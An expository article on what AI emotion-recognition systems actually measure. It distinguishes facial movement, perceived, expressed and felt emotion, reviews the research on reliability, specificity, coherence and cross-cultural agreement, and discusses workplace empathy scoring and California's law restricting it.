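# What AI emotion recognition measures: faces, feelings, benchmarks and bans

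## What a model claims when it names an emotion

Emotion recognition is the use of software to identify people's emotions from recordings of their faces, voices, words or bodily signals. Companies have sold it for years. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces and feelings, notes that by 2018 Microsoft was offering developers a tool it said could detect what a person was feeling from video of their face. Tools of that kind did only this job, but multimodal models, AI models that take in more than one kind of input, such as images, sound and text, do it as one task among many. A user can upload a clip of a colleague and ask how the colleague feels. The model answers in ordinary sentences, so users can easily miss that the same sentence could mean several things.

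If a call-centre worker on a video call with a customer smiles at the camera and says "I'm fine", a multimodal model processing the recording might output "she is happy". That sentence could express at least five different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Applied to the worker | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The corners of her lips rose | Her face moved in that way |
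| Perceived emotion | People who watch the clip would call her happy | Most of a stated group of observers pick that word |
| Expressed emotion | She means to come across as happy | Happiness is what she is trying to convey, whether or not she feels it |
| Felt emotion | She feels happy | She has that experience during the call |
| Condition or conduct | She is content in her job, or will stay in it | Her state lasts, or she acts as predicted, over the following months |

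Each claim is further from what the camera recorded than the one before it, and proving one does not prove another. The worker can feel happy with a still face, convey a happiness she does not feel, or look happy to every observer because her mouth turns up at rest.

### From movement to feeling

Researchers describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks visible movement into numbered action units, each of which corresponds to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 12 is the pull on the lip corners and action unit 6 the raising of the cheeks, so the worker's smile might go down as 6 and 12 together or as 12 alone. A coder who writes down "12" has said nothing about happiness. (European regulators draw much the same line when they separate detecting a smile from inferring an emotion.)

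Even this lowest claim comes with error. Human coders train for many weeks and still disagree. For *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (2019), Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues hired fifteen certified coders to study actors' faces and dropped three whose average agreement with fellow coders fell below 0.60. The eleven who finished the work averaged 0.75. Software can also do the coding. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study across North America, Europe and Japan, researchers trained a neural network to score 36 kinds of facial action in 45,231 reaction videos. The network sampled one frame per second, and the researchers averaged each score over the whole video. Such averages can show that a person smiled, but not whether the smile came before or after something they said.

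Before a model can label a movement "happy", somebody has to choose how to describe emotions. Most research uses categories, mainly anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, although some scientists now propose distinct displays for twenty or more emotions. The main alternative is to rate a feeling on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation (many papers write "arousal") runs from calm to excited. Contentment and elation are both pleasant but differ widely in activation. Neither a category nor a score shows by itself whose judgment it records. A valence of 0.8 might be the average rating that observers gave the clip or the rating that the worker gave herself.

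An observer label is another person's annotation of someone's emotion, and it is evidence of perceived emotion. A self-report is the person's own statement, and it is usually the only access anyone has to felt emotion. It is also evidence of expressed emotion if the researcher asks about that separately. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts combining text and images from 1,101 people, who labelled both the emotion an event had caused in them and the emotion they expressed in the post about it. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers each tried to reconstruct the author's answers. The study measured agreement with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. Readers scored 0.57 against one another and 0.47 against the author. Although the study used posts, the same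 problem applies to faces, because a model could agree with observers about as well as they agree with one another and still agree less well with the person's self-report.

The worker's "I'm fine" is also a self-report, though a weak one, and it isn't a claim to be happy. She says it to a customer while her employer may be recording, and people often use the phrase to close a subject.

Claims about a lasting condition or future conduct go furthest beyond what a clip shows, and institutions have acted on them. Barrett and colleagues describe how the FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration trained agents to detect emotions and other intentions from facial configurations in order to stop terrorists. An employer makes a similar inference when it treats a run of unsmiling calls as a sign that a worker is burnt out or about to resign. To test that inference, someone would have to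 follow many such workers and count how many burn out or resign, because studying the clips more closely would not settle it.

All five claims are about the person in the recording, whereas evoked emotion is what a viewer feels in response. The smile may reassure the customer and irritate a supervisor who knows that the queue is long, but neither reaction changes whether the worker is happy. Images labelled with how they made viewers feel therefore cannot support a statement about the people pictured in them.

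Researchers often write as if the choice among these claims had already been made. In a survey of the field, Shou, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*, define the task as inferring "human emotional states" from speech, text, facial expressions and physiological signals. Their formal definition is narrower. A dataset *D* pairs recordings *X* with labels *Y*, and training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error as small as possible:

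θ* = argmin E[ *L*( *f*(*X*; θ), *Y* ) ], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *D*

Here *f* is the model and *L* is a penalty for departing from the label. The formula has no term for what the person felt. If observers supplied *Y*, a perfect model predicts what observers would say. Its predictions would be tied to felt emotion only if *Y* came from self-reports. Some newer systems also output an explanation ("her eyes crinkle, so the joy is genuine"). The explanation draws on the same recording, so it adds no new kind of evidence.

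### Validity and the backward step

A test is valid when it measures what people say it measures. A bathroom scale measures weight well but fitness badly, and making it more precise would not make it a better measure of fitness. Psychologists use the term construct validity when the thing being measured, such as intelligence or emotion, can't be observed directly. Validity depends on both the output and the claim it is used to support. When a model labels a worker "happy", the label may be well tested as a claim about how observers would judge her but untested as a claim about what she feels.

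Barrett and colleagues call inferring happiness from a smile a reverse inference. It requires p(happy | smile), the probability that a person is happy given that she smiles. Experiments in which scientists induce an emotion and film the face measure p(smile | happy) instead, and the two can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worker feels happy in 20 of her 100 calls and smiles in 16 of those. Her job requires smiling, so she also smiles in 40 of the other 80. Then p(smile | happy) is 16/20, or 80 per cent. But she smiles in 56 calls altogether, so p(happy | smile) is 16/56, or about 29 per cent. A model that output "happy" at every smile would be wrong in 40 of those 56 calls.

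Barrett and colleagues set criteria for such inferences. Reliability is how regularly the movement accompanies the emotion. They count rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support, so the worker's 80 per cent qualifies. Specificity is how rarely the movement occurs without the emotion, and they would class her 50 per cent as moderate. Despite these figures, the inference fails because happy calls are uncommon. The third criterion, generalisability, is whether the pattern holds across situations and populations.

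Their fourth criterion is validity, which requires that the person really be in the state, preferably as shown by measures that don't depend on anyone's judgement. They write that studies almost never address it. Perhaps no evidence about felt emotion can meet this standard, since a self-report is also a judgement. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, go further and deny that people have any ground truth for what other people's faces indicate. A workable compromise is to treat a private self-report, given close to the moment, as good but fallible evidence of feeling, and to say so whenever a model's score relies on it.

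When the criteria aren't met, Barrett and colleagues advise writers to say "smile" instead of "expression of happiness". *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) points out that the word "expression" implies that an emotion caused the facial movement, while a perceiver has direct access only to the physical display. A camera also records only the physical display.

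### Four theories of what a face shows

Which claims a model could ever get right depends on how faces relate to emotions, and psychologists have disagreed about that for decades.

Basic emotion theory took hold in the late 1960s through Ekman and his mentor Silvan Tomkins, who built on Darwin. Its proponents hold that a small number of emotions evolved, each with a characteristic facial configuration, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. Current versions treat the configuration as a prototype around which real expressions vary, and proponents attribute larger departures to other processes, such as display rules, the social norms about which feelings to show. They would expect a model to succeed with movement, with perceived and expressed emotion, and with felt emotion where people have no reason to disguise it. People in a call centre have many reasons to do so. Ekman and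 Friesen addressed disguise by distinguishing "felt" smiles from "false" ones, partly by the raised cheeks of action unit 6. This distinction has not always held up outside the laboratory. Scherer and colleagues recount a study of airline passengers reporting lost luggage, in which "felt" smiles were closely related to other people's ratings of the passengers' good humour but only weakly related to the passengers' own ratings.

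Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion starts from the variation within each emotion that basic emotion theorists explain away. In this theory, "anger" names a population of unlike episodes, and the brain assembles each one from past experience and learned concepts to suit the situation. An angry person may scowl, laugh or sit very still, and none of these is a distorted version of real anger. Barrett's favourite illustration, which she revisits in *Context Reconsidered*, is a cropped photograph of a woman's face. Its emotional meaning changes once viewers learn that it shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A constructionist would expect claims about facial movement to succeed, and claims about perceived emotion to succeed among observers who share the same concepts and know the context. Inferring felt emotion from a face alone should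 beat chance but fail too often for anyone to rely on it. A model with much more information, such as the whole conversation and the worker's usual manner, might do better.

Appraisal theorists link emotions to facial movements through the way a person evaluates an event. In Klaus Scherer's component process model, a person checks in sequence whether an event is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or obstructs their goals, and whether they can cope with it. Each result moves the face in a particular way. A sudden event should raise the brows, for example, and an obstructive one should lower them and tighten the lids and lips. Observers, on this theory, first infer the evaluations and then arrive at a word such as "afraid". Scherer and colleagues tested part of this with twenty professional actors, who each enacted thirteen emotions after imagining a fitting event. The actors used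 many of the predicted movements, and untrained observers inferred the emotions about as accurately as in earlier research. These results support claims about expressed and perceived emotion more strongly than claims about felt emotion, because actors who set out to show an emotion may move their faces the way people believe emotions look. An appraisal theorist would trust the claim "she found that remark pleasant" more than "she is happy", and would want video that preserves the timing of the facial movements.

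The behavioural ecology view, which Alan Fridlund developed from the early 1990s out of research on animal signals, explains facial expressions as tools for influencing other people, without reference to emotion. Where a basic emotion theorist sees happiness in a smile, Patterson and colleagues see a move to get the other person to play or affiliate. They give the example of an on-screen tutor that smiles at a child's correct answer. Nobody concludes that the computer is happy, and they think human faces work the same way. The worker's smile would then mean something like "let's keep this friendly", whatever her mood. Supporters of this view would expect claims about movement to succeed, and claims about expressed emotion too if they were restated as claims about social intent. They would also support a short-term prediction that she will go on cooperating with the customer, but would regard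 felt happiness as the wrong thing to look for in a face.

No camp disputes the weakest of these claims. The camps disagree about whether a model can identify what a person feels. Even under the most optimistic theory, a face reveals felt emotion only when the person is not managing her expression, and service workers routinely manage theirs as part of the job.

### A score for empathy

Nicolle Pillion answers patients' phone calls at Kaiser Permanente, a health-care provider with more than nine million patients in California. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with technology designed to score her empathy. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported her case in CalMatters on 30 September 2026, the day California's governor signed several laws on AI at work. One of them prohibits employers from predicting a worker's emotional state, according to Lost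 Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026).

Hoarseness is a property of sound, the vocal counterpart of an action unit. Software that links a smooth, warm tone with empathy could give a hoarse voice a lower score, and a human listener might do the same for a sentence or two before adjusting. Neither reaction shows whether Pillion means to convey concern or feels it. Empathy also fits the emotion categories badly, since it is partly a skill. The software company NiCE markets it as one. Its *Case Study* of a Kaiser pharmacy call centre that takes 2.3 million calls a year lists automating "soft skill evaluations" among the goals and automatic scoring of empathy among the features. Such a score turns a measure of how one call sounded into a judgement of what sort of worker someone is. A hospital presumably cares most about whether the patient felt looked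 after, which is evoked emotion, and the direct way to find out is to ask the patient.

The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) reported, from interviews with nurses, that Kaiser began testing a tool to score empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients in summer 2024 and ended the tests that November. One nurse said that the AI "would grade us wrong all the time". Kaiser says that its contact-centre tools have human review and oversight, but it declined to answer questions about this one, so outsiders can't tell what its scores were checked against. No public record identifies the software that Pillion struggled with as this tool or as NiCE's product.

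Another nurse told The Markup about a call with an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to take time to comfort her but held back because she feared a longer call would lower her monthly performance score. Software that rated the call's warmth might well have given it a low score, which would have accurately reflected what the nurse expressed but not what she felt.

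## How closely faces, voices and bodies follow feelings

The nurse who held back her comfort felt one thing and expressed another. Software that infers feelings from recordings can tolerate some calls like hers if they are uncommon, so its users need to know how common they are. Psychologists use the term coherence for how closely a person's feelings, expressions and bodily changes vary together. *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two angry people. One furrows the brow and raises the voice while heart rate and blood pressure climb, so almost any sensor would detect the anger. The other gives a friendly smile, with no change in heart rate, and no sensor would detect the anger.

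### Three premises

Inferring anger from a scowl requires three assumptions: angry people usually scowl (reliability), people who aren't angry seldom do (specificity), and both hold for the people and situations in question (generalisability). A company that wants to find every angry customer depends mostly on reliability, while a manager who disciplines a worker for looking angry depends on specificity.

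Barrett and colleagues take their thresholds for grading the evidence from a scale that the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner proposed in 1999. On this scale, 70 per cent or more counts as strong support, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate, 20 to 39 per cent as weak and anything lower as none. Haidt and Keltner devised it for experiments in which observers name the emotion in a photograph, so a critic could call it too strict for spontaneous expressions. But both were sympathetic to basic emotion theory, and a laxer scale would accept weaker evidence for judging from someone's face that they are angry.

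### How often the predicted face appears

In a typical test of reliability, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, ask them what they feel and film their faces. Coders then check for the predicted action units, which are 6 and 12 for happiness and 1, 2, 5 and 26 for surprise. The surprise units raise the brows, widen the eyes and drop the jaw. Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled such studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021).

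Durán and Fernández-Dols ran three meta-analyses. One included only studies that looked for the full predicted expression, and the average co-occurrence was .13, meaning that the expression appeared in about 13 of every 100 emotional episodes. When they also counted partial expressions, the average rose to .23. (An earlier version of the analysis counted an expression as partial if it included at least one action unit from the predicted set.) The other meta-analysis tested whether people who reported a stronger emotion also showed more of the predicted expression. The average correlation was .30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Disgust had the closest link with its predicted face and surprise the loosest. The researchers concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted signals.

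Witkower, Rule and Tracy, in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They calculated that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also criticised Durán and Fernández-Dols for leaving out studies that follow the same person through several emotional episodes, and for keeping studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. Witkower and colleagues argue that including those studies would make the effects even larger.

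Much of this dispute is about the word "reliably". Witkower and colleagues use it to mean that an association is well established and large by the standards of the field. Durán and Fernández-Dols use it to mean that if an emotion produces a facial signal, the signal should regularly appear with the emotion. Comparing the association with other effects in psychology doesn't answer them, because in basic emotion theory facial expressions are signals, and a signal that is missing from at least three out of four episodes is a poor one. Barrett and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, when they warned that results above chance are often low in absolute terms.

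Both sides can accept a correlation of .30, because it can be strong evidence of a link across a group and still be a poor guide to what one person feels. In a sample of a thousand people, such a correlation would lie about ten standard errors from zero, too far to be plausibly explained by chance. But differences in facial intensity would account for only 9 per cent (.30 squared) of the variance in reported feeling. Using the face to guess how strongly each person felt would give errors only about 5 per cent smaller than guessing the group average every time. If both measures follow a normal distribution, someone who bet that the person with the stronger expression in a random pair also had the stronger feeling would be right about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

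The complaint about excluded studies is harder to dismiss. Some people smile at everything and others barely move their faces, so comparing people mixes up habit and feeling. By following one person, researchers can test whether she smiles more when she is happier than usual. The link within one person may well be stronger, but a model could use it only if it had many recordings of her along with her own reports of her feelings. A user who uploads a single clip of a colleague supplies neither. Even for known individuals, the rate of .23 would have to triple to reach the range that Haidt and Keltner called strong.

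### What averaging recovers

The best evidence that faces follow feelings comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. Alan Cowen and colleagues used webcams to record people watching short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes, collecting 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos. Viewers described their feelings by choosing from 34 emotion words and rating the intensity of each one they chose. The researchers found 21 distinct dimensions in these reports that English-language and Japanese participants shared. Using emotion labels that human raters and a neural network gave each recording, they could predict at least 12 of these dimensions from people's faces.

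Twelve dimensions is double the six emotions most earlier studies used, and the result undermines the idea that a face shows little beyond whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. But sadness and anger fell into a single dimension, as did fear and anxiety, and joy and relief. Software built on these results could often detect that a customer was upset but would struggle to distinguish anger from sadness.

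The model's predictions were much more accurate when they used many viewers' faces. When it used one American viewer's recording to predict how a video made Americans feel on average, its predictions correlated .26 with the actual averages. For one Japanese viewer, the correlation was .14. After the researchers averaged the expressions of many viewers of the same video and corrected for the limited number of viewers, the correlations rose to .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan.

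The reason is arithmetical. One American recording captured only 14.5 per cent of the variance in the average American expression that was useful for the prediction. If one recording captures a share *q*, the average of *N* recordings captures

share(*N*) = *Nq* / (*Nq* + 1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.145, ten recordings capture about 63 per cent and fifty about 89 per cent. Averaging across people cancels out personal quirks and leaves the common reaction, so a film studio that wants to know whether a trailer amuses people can learn a good deal from fifty faces. An employer who averages fifty calls by the same worker gains much less, because the average removes what was peculiar to particular calls but keeps whatever is permanent about her, such as a mouth that turns up at rest or a habit of being polite to strangers.

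These correlations describe the typical reaction to a video, so they don't show how accurately one viewer's feelings can be predicted. The researchers also compared people's reports with their own faces and with other people's. About 70 per cent of the variation in reported feeling that expressions could explain was specific to the individual. A person's own face therefore provided information about their report that other people's faces could not, which supports the optimists' view. The researchers couldn't determine how accurate a prediction about one person could be, because they had no way to estimate how consistently individuals reported their feelings.

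The recordings probably overstate how closely faces follow feelings. On-screen instructions told participants to "Use your face expressively" and to react so that others could understand their feelings. The researchers added this request after people in a pilot study said they had held back their expressions. So the data partly record emotion that people expressed on request for a camera. A service worker whose employer tells her to stay pleasant whatever happens may instead have to hide what she feels.

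Cowen and four of his co-authors worked for Hume AI, a company that sells emotion measurement, and six more worked for Google Research, which partly funded the study. Their employers had an interest in evidence that faces reveal a lot about feelings. That gives more weight to the researchers' statement that, because individuals varied so much, their findings do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of underlying emotional states.

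### The face without the feeling

Researchers have studied specificity far less. Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall figure for it, because most published experiments don't report how often an expression appears when the emotion is absent. For example, researchers induce disgust in people, film them and count how many wrinkle their noses, but less often count how many people do so when they are confused or squinting into the sun.

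Ekman and Friesen called a smile with raised cheeks "felt". Carlos Crivelli and colleagues looked for this smile in judo fighters who had just won their matches. In one study, 8 of 55 winners produced it, all while interacting with other people, and in another, 25 of 119 did. Engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Most winners did not smile this way, even though winning a match is likely as good an occasion for happiness as researchers will find outside a laboratory.

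Children learn early to smile without feeling happy. The psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschoolers a gift for finishing a task, then gave them a beautifully wrapped but disappointing one, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. While a friendly stranger watched, the children smiled with raised cheeks and said thank you. They also slumped, looked down and made disparaging remarks about the present, so a system that analyzed posture and words as well as faces might have detected their disappointment.

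Professional actors offer a different test, because they make their living by conveying emotions that audiences believe. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a scene to play, such as a biker who leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people rated the scenes without seeing the photographs, and the researchers used those ratings to sort the scenes into thirteen emotion categories. Three expert coders recorded the action units in each face. The researchers then scored how well the face matched the predicted one:

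*m* = 2 × (action units in common) / (total action units in both faces)

If the predicted smile is action units 6 and 12 and the actor shows 12 and 25 (parted lips), the two share one unit, so *m* is 2 × 1 / 4, or 0.5.

Most categories had median scores below 0.4. Fear and surprise reached 0.44, happiness 0.50 and awe 0.63, though awe had only two scenes. When the scene called for anger, actors scowled about 30 per cent of the time, and about half of all scowls came from scenes about something else. More intense scenes did not produce more typical faces. Among the intense scenes alone, the average proportion of matching faces that belonged to another emotion rose from 58 to 77 per cent.

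A basic emotion theorist could fairly reply to that last result that a scowl in a scene labelled "sadness" may have expressed anger that was also part of the scene, since raters had found more emotions in the intense scenes than in the mild ones. The photographs are also still, and they show what actors convey, which may not be what they feel. Barrett is a co-author of this study, and the main meta-analysis of bodily signals also came from her group. Much of the sceptical evidence therefore comes from one research group, although Durán and Fernández-Dols reached their estimates separately in Madrid. Much of the optimistic evidence similarly comes from Hume AI.

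### What a detected expression is worth

The missing data on specificity matter because specificity largely determines how often a model that detects an expression would be right about the emotion. Suppose a worker shows the predicted expression in 23 per cent of her angry moments and in 5 per cent of her other moments, and she is angry 5 per cent of the time. The 23 per cent is an assumption based on Durán and Fernández-Dols's average across six emotions, counting partial expressions, and the other two figures are guesses.

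Suppose a woman is angry in 500 of 10,000 moments and, in 115 of those, shows an expression that software treats as a sign of anger. She also shows it in 475 of the 9,500 moments when she is not angry. Software that detected every one of these expressions would raise 590 alerts, and she would be angry in 115 of them, or about 19 per cent.

A balanced test of six emotions with 6,000 clips has 1,000 clips of angry people. The same expression appears in 230 of those and in 250 of the other 5,000, so 230 of the 480 detections, or about 48 per cent, are of angry people. The faces and software are the same as before, and only the share of angry moments has changed. An accuracy figure from a balanced test therefore does not apply to a workplace where anger is rare.

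The guess about other moments affects the answer even more, as the table shows. Each cell gives the chance that a detected expression means anger, with the 23 per cent held fixed.

| Other moments that show the expression | Anger fills 5% of moments | Anger fills one sixth of moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 82% |
| 5% | 19% | 48% |
| 10% | 11% | 32% |

The actors' photographs allow a rough check on which row is realistic. About 128 of the scenes were angry, and scowls in 30 per cent of those comes to 38. If half of all scowls occurred in scenes without anger, there were another 38 or so in the remaining 476 scenes, or 8 per cent. At those rates, if people were angry in 5 per cent of moments, a scowl would mean anger about one time in six. Actors in dramatic scenes are poor stand-ins for people at work, but this estimate gives no reason to favour the top row.

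The 19 per cent is almost four times the 5 per cent that a blind guess would achieve. A researcher searching thousands of hours of video for angry episodes would save a great deal of time, provided that she checked each clip herself, but a manager who acted on every alert would be wrong about four times in five. The absence of the expression would help neither of them much, since it lowers the chance of anger only from 5 per cent to about 4. The calculation also assumes perfect detection, whereas coding software makes more mistakes on everyday footage than on well-lit, posed faces, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

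### Bodies

If people can easily manage their faces, signals they can't readily control might track feelings better. Heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and sweating depend on the autonomic nervous system, and sensors can record them without relying on anyone's opinion. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares two hypotheses. Under the fingerprint hypothesis, each emotion has its own bodily pattern, which varies a little between occasions but remains recognisable. The population hypothesis applies the theory of constructed emotion to the body. Under this hypothesis, the body prepares for whatever action the situation demands, so shouting in anger and freezing in anger produce different patterns.

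A meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced emotions in healthy adults found that average effects increased for 59.4 per cent of the autonomic measures. But the pattern of responses did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, even with statistical classifiers that could combine many measures. Results also varied widely within each emotion, and the method of inducing it, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of the variation. Blood pressure in anger can rise, fall or stay the same, according to Barrett and colleagues.

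Robert Levenson, a leading defender of the fingerprint hypothesis, argues that photographs and film clips are too weak to provoke the full bodily pattern, which would appear in real life. His argument is reasonable, and a meta-analysis of laboratory studies can't refute it. But even if he is right, researchers have yet to demonstrate the fingerprints. Individual studies sometimes find bodily patterns that distinguish emotions, but Barrett and colleagues report that those patterns change from study to study, even when the methods and the population sampled are the same. A classifier trained on data from one experiment could therefore score well on that experiment and fail on the next.

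A wristband may well detect that its wearer has become agitated, as some sellers claim, but the results weaken the common claim that it can identify the emotion. It has no good basis for calling the agitation anger, since excitement, fear and climbing stairs can all raise the heart rate. The results also explain why researchers who study faces still rely on self-report despite its faults, since they have no bodily measurement to check it against.

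Theorists disagree about how closely feeling, behaviour and body should track one another. Mauss and colleagues divide them into two camps. One holds that an emotion is a central mechanism that, once triggered, coordinates all three, so coherence should be substantial and should increase as the emotion becomes more intense. The other, which includes constructionists, holds that no such mechanism exists and sees little reason to expect coherence. Mauss and colleagues take a position in between, that some coherence exists but its degree depends on the person, the emotion, the context and which two responses are compared, and they judge that two decades of research generally support it. If so, a single accuracy figure for an emotion-recognition system would hide large differences between the people it labels, and most of the errors would fall on the people with the least coherent responses.

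### Voices

A system that scores phone calls can't use facial movements. Mauss and colleagues count tone of voice as expressive behaviour, alongside facial movement and posture, but note that the three shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly in every situation, even if a central mechanism exists, so figures for faces can't stand in for figures for voices. Barrett and colleagues quote two proponents of distinct emotional expressions, Keltner, who is also a co-author of Cowen's study, and the psychologist Daniel Cordaro, as saying that neither facial movements nor vocal cues correspond one-to-one with experiences of emotion.

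Infants of 14 months are more willing to touch an object when a caregiver's tone is positive than when it is negative, and the tone influences them more than the caregiver's face or words do. This is evidence that infants perceive a tone as pleasant or unpleasant, but it doesn't establish that the caregiver feels what the infant hears, since parents routinely put alarm into their voices to keep a child away from a socket. Voices also have a problem with specificity, because a hoarse or flat voice like Nicolle Pillion's is present in every call, whatever the speaker feels.

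Supporters have a better argument for multimodal models, which is that several weak signals can add up to a strong one. In the worked example, a detected expression multiplies the odds of anger by 4.6 (23 divided by 5). If a tense tone of voice were equally informative, and independent of the face, the two together would multiply the odds by about 21, raising the chance of anger from 5 per cent to about 53. But the face and voice may not be independent. A worker who forces a smile usually brightens her voice too, and a person with a severe resting face may also have a gruff voice. When signals share a cause other than the emotion, the second adds less than the multiplication suggests, and only measurements of both together could show how much less.

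### Context

Situations also influence what people think they see in a face. Le Mau and colleagues asked one group to rate the actors' faces alone and another to rate each face with its scene; they already had ratings of the scenes alone. Ratings of a face with its scene had a median correlation of .84 with ratings of the scene alone and .66 with ratings of the face alone. People who saw both judged the actor's emotion more by the story than by the face. Anger was the only emotion for which the face counted for more.

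The setting's influence on how people read a face varies. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, children and adults saw scowling faces on bodies that held a soiled nappy, which suggests disgust. Children looked back and forth between face and body, while adults looked at the face and judged it alone. In another experiment, which Barrett discusses in *Context Reconsidered*, a wrinkled nose that normally reads as disgust could look like anger on a body with clenched fists. On the traditional account, a face has a meaning of its own, which the setting adjusts. Barrett argues that the setting helps to create the meaning, so a face without one has no fixed emotional meaning. On either account, a system that analyses only the cropped face discards information that people use.

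It is less certain that the added information makes a model more accurate about felt emotion. In the worked example, context changes the starting estimate. Suppose that a customer has just shouted at the worker, and that workers in general are angry in 40 per cent of such moments, another invented figure. The same detected expression now means anger about 75 per cent of the time, up from 19. But even if her face showed nothing, the estimate would be about 35 per cent, so the customer's shouting accounts for much of the increase. Inferring anger from the shouting is sensible for workers as a group, but it could easily be wrong for a worker who has learned not to be bothered by shouting and who frowns because she is looking for the customer's order number. The model would label her angry largely because of somebody else's behaviour.

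## Whether expressions mean the same across cultures

Companies sell the same emotion-recognition software in many countries, and people give multimodal models clips from all over the world. Researchers who ask whether emotional expressions are "universal" often treat three separate questions as one: whether people in different cultures feel the same thing in the same situation, whether they move their faces in the same way when they feel the same thing, and whether observers in different cultures read the same meaning into the same face.

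A model that predicts what observers would say about a face relies on different cultures reading expressions the same way, unless its labels come from its users' culture. A model that infers what someone feels from their face relies on people in different cultures making the same facial movements when they feel the same emotion. If it also uses context, for example by inferring that a worker is angry because a customer is shouting at them, it relies on the same situations causing the same emotions too. But being shouted at may anger workers in one country and shame them in another. Most of the evidence is about how people read expressions, probably because showing people photographs is much easier than provoking emotions in them.

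### Choosing from a list

By the end of the 1960s, Ekman and the psychologist Carroll Izard had each found that people in Western and Eastern countries mostly agreed on which emotion word matched a posed face. Ekman (1993) recalls that Tomkins advised both without telling either about the other, so their studies were independent. But people in the countries they studied might have learned the expressions from one another's films and magazines. To rule this out, Ekman and his colleagues worked with the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea with far less exposure to outside media.

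The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results of a 1969 study in which observers chose an emotion word for each photograph of a face. Americans picked the predicted word for between 69 and 97 per cent of faces, depending on the emotion. Fore observers who answered in Pidgin picked it for 99 per cent of happy faces, but only 46 per cent of fearful ones and 29 per cent of disgusted ones. Among those who answered in the Fore language, 56 per cent called the sad face angry.

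For a second study, published in 1971, Ekman and Friesen replaced the words with stories. An adult heard, for example, that a man's child had died, and then picked one of three photographs. Agreement rose sharply, to between 81 and 87 per cent on most trials with the sadness story. This result made the Fore famous, but it depended heavily on which other two faces were shown. With the fear story, 87 per cent of adults chose the fearful face when the alternatives showed disgust and sadness, but only 28 per cent did when the alternatives showed surprise and sadness. Guessing would have given 33 per cent. Children often scored higher than adults, but they chose between only two photographs, so guessing would have given 50 per cent.

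Critics think that choosing from a few options raises agreement because people can eliminate answers they have already used and can choose correctly without using the full concept of an emotion. Someone who could see only that a face was unpleasant and highly activated would narrow six common emotion words to three (afraid, angry and disgusted) and be right a third of the time, twice the rate of guessing. An observer who could distinguish only pleasant from unpleasant would have been right every time the Fore had to find the happy face beside a fearful and an angry one. That ability would not have helped with the anger story when the other faces showed fear and sadness, yet 87 per cent of Fore adults chose correctly, so the distinction alone can't explain the Fore results. However, the story described the person as "about to fight", which may have led people to look for a face ready for action.

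In *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018) tested the task itself by inventing vocal sounds for emotion categories that have no English word and are not thought to be universal. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, like Chinese and American participants, still matched the sounds to the stories more often than chance. If people can match invented signals, success on the task is weak evidence that a signal evolved.

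### Sorting and naming faces

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) asked visitors to a Boston museum and Himba herders in remote villages in Namibia to sort 36 photographs into piles, so that everyone in a pile felt the same. The photographs showed six African American people, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. Half the participants in each group sorted freely, without being given any emotion words. The other half first heard six words, such as "anger" and "fear", in their own language.

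Without the words, Americans separated smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed pouting faces with wrinkled noses. The Himba grouped the smiling faces and the wide-eyed faces but did not separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. Averaged over both conditions, 67 per cent of faces ended up in a pile dominated by their own category for Americans, compared with 50 per cent for the Himba. Hearing the words brought the Americans' groups into line with all six categories, but the Himba's much less so. However, the share of matching faces across both cultures rose only from 54 to 59 per cent with the words, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

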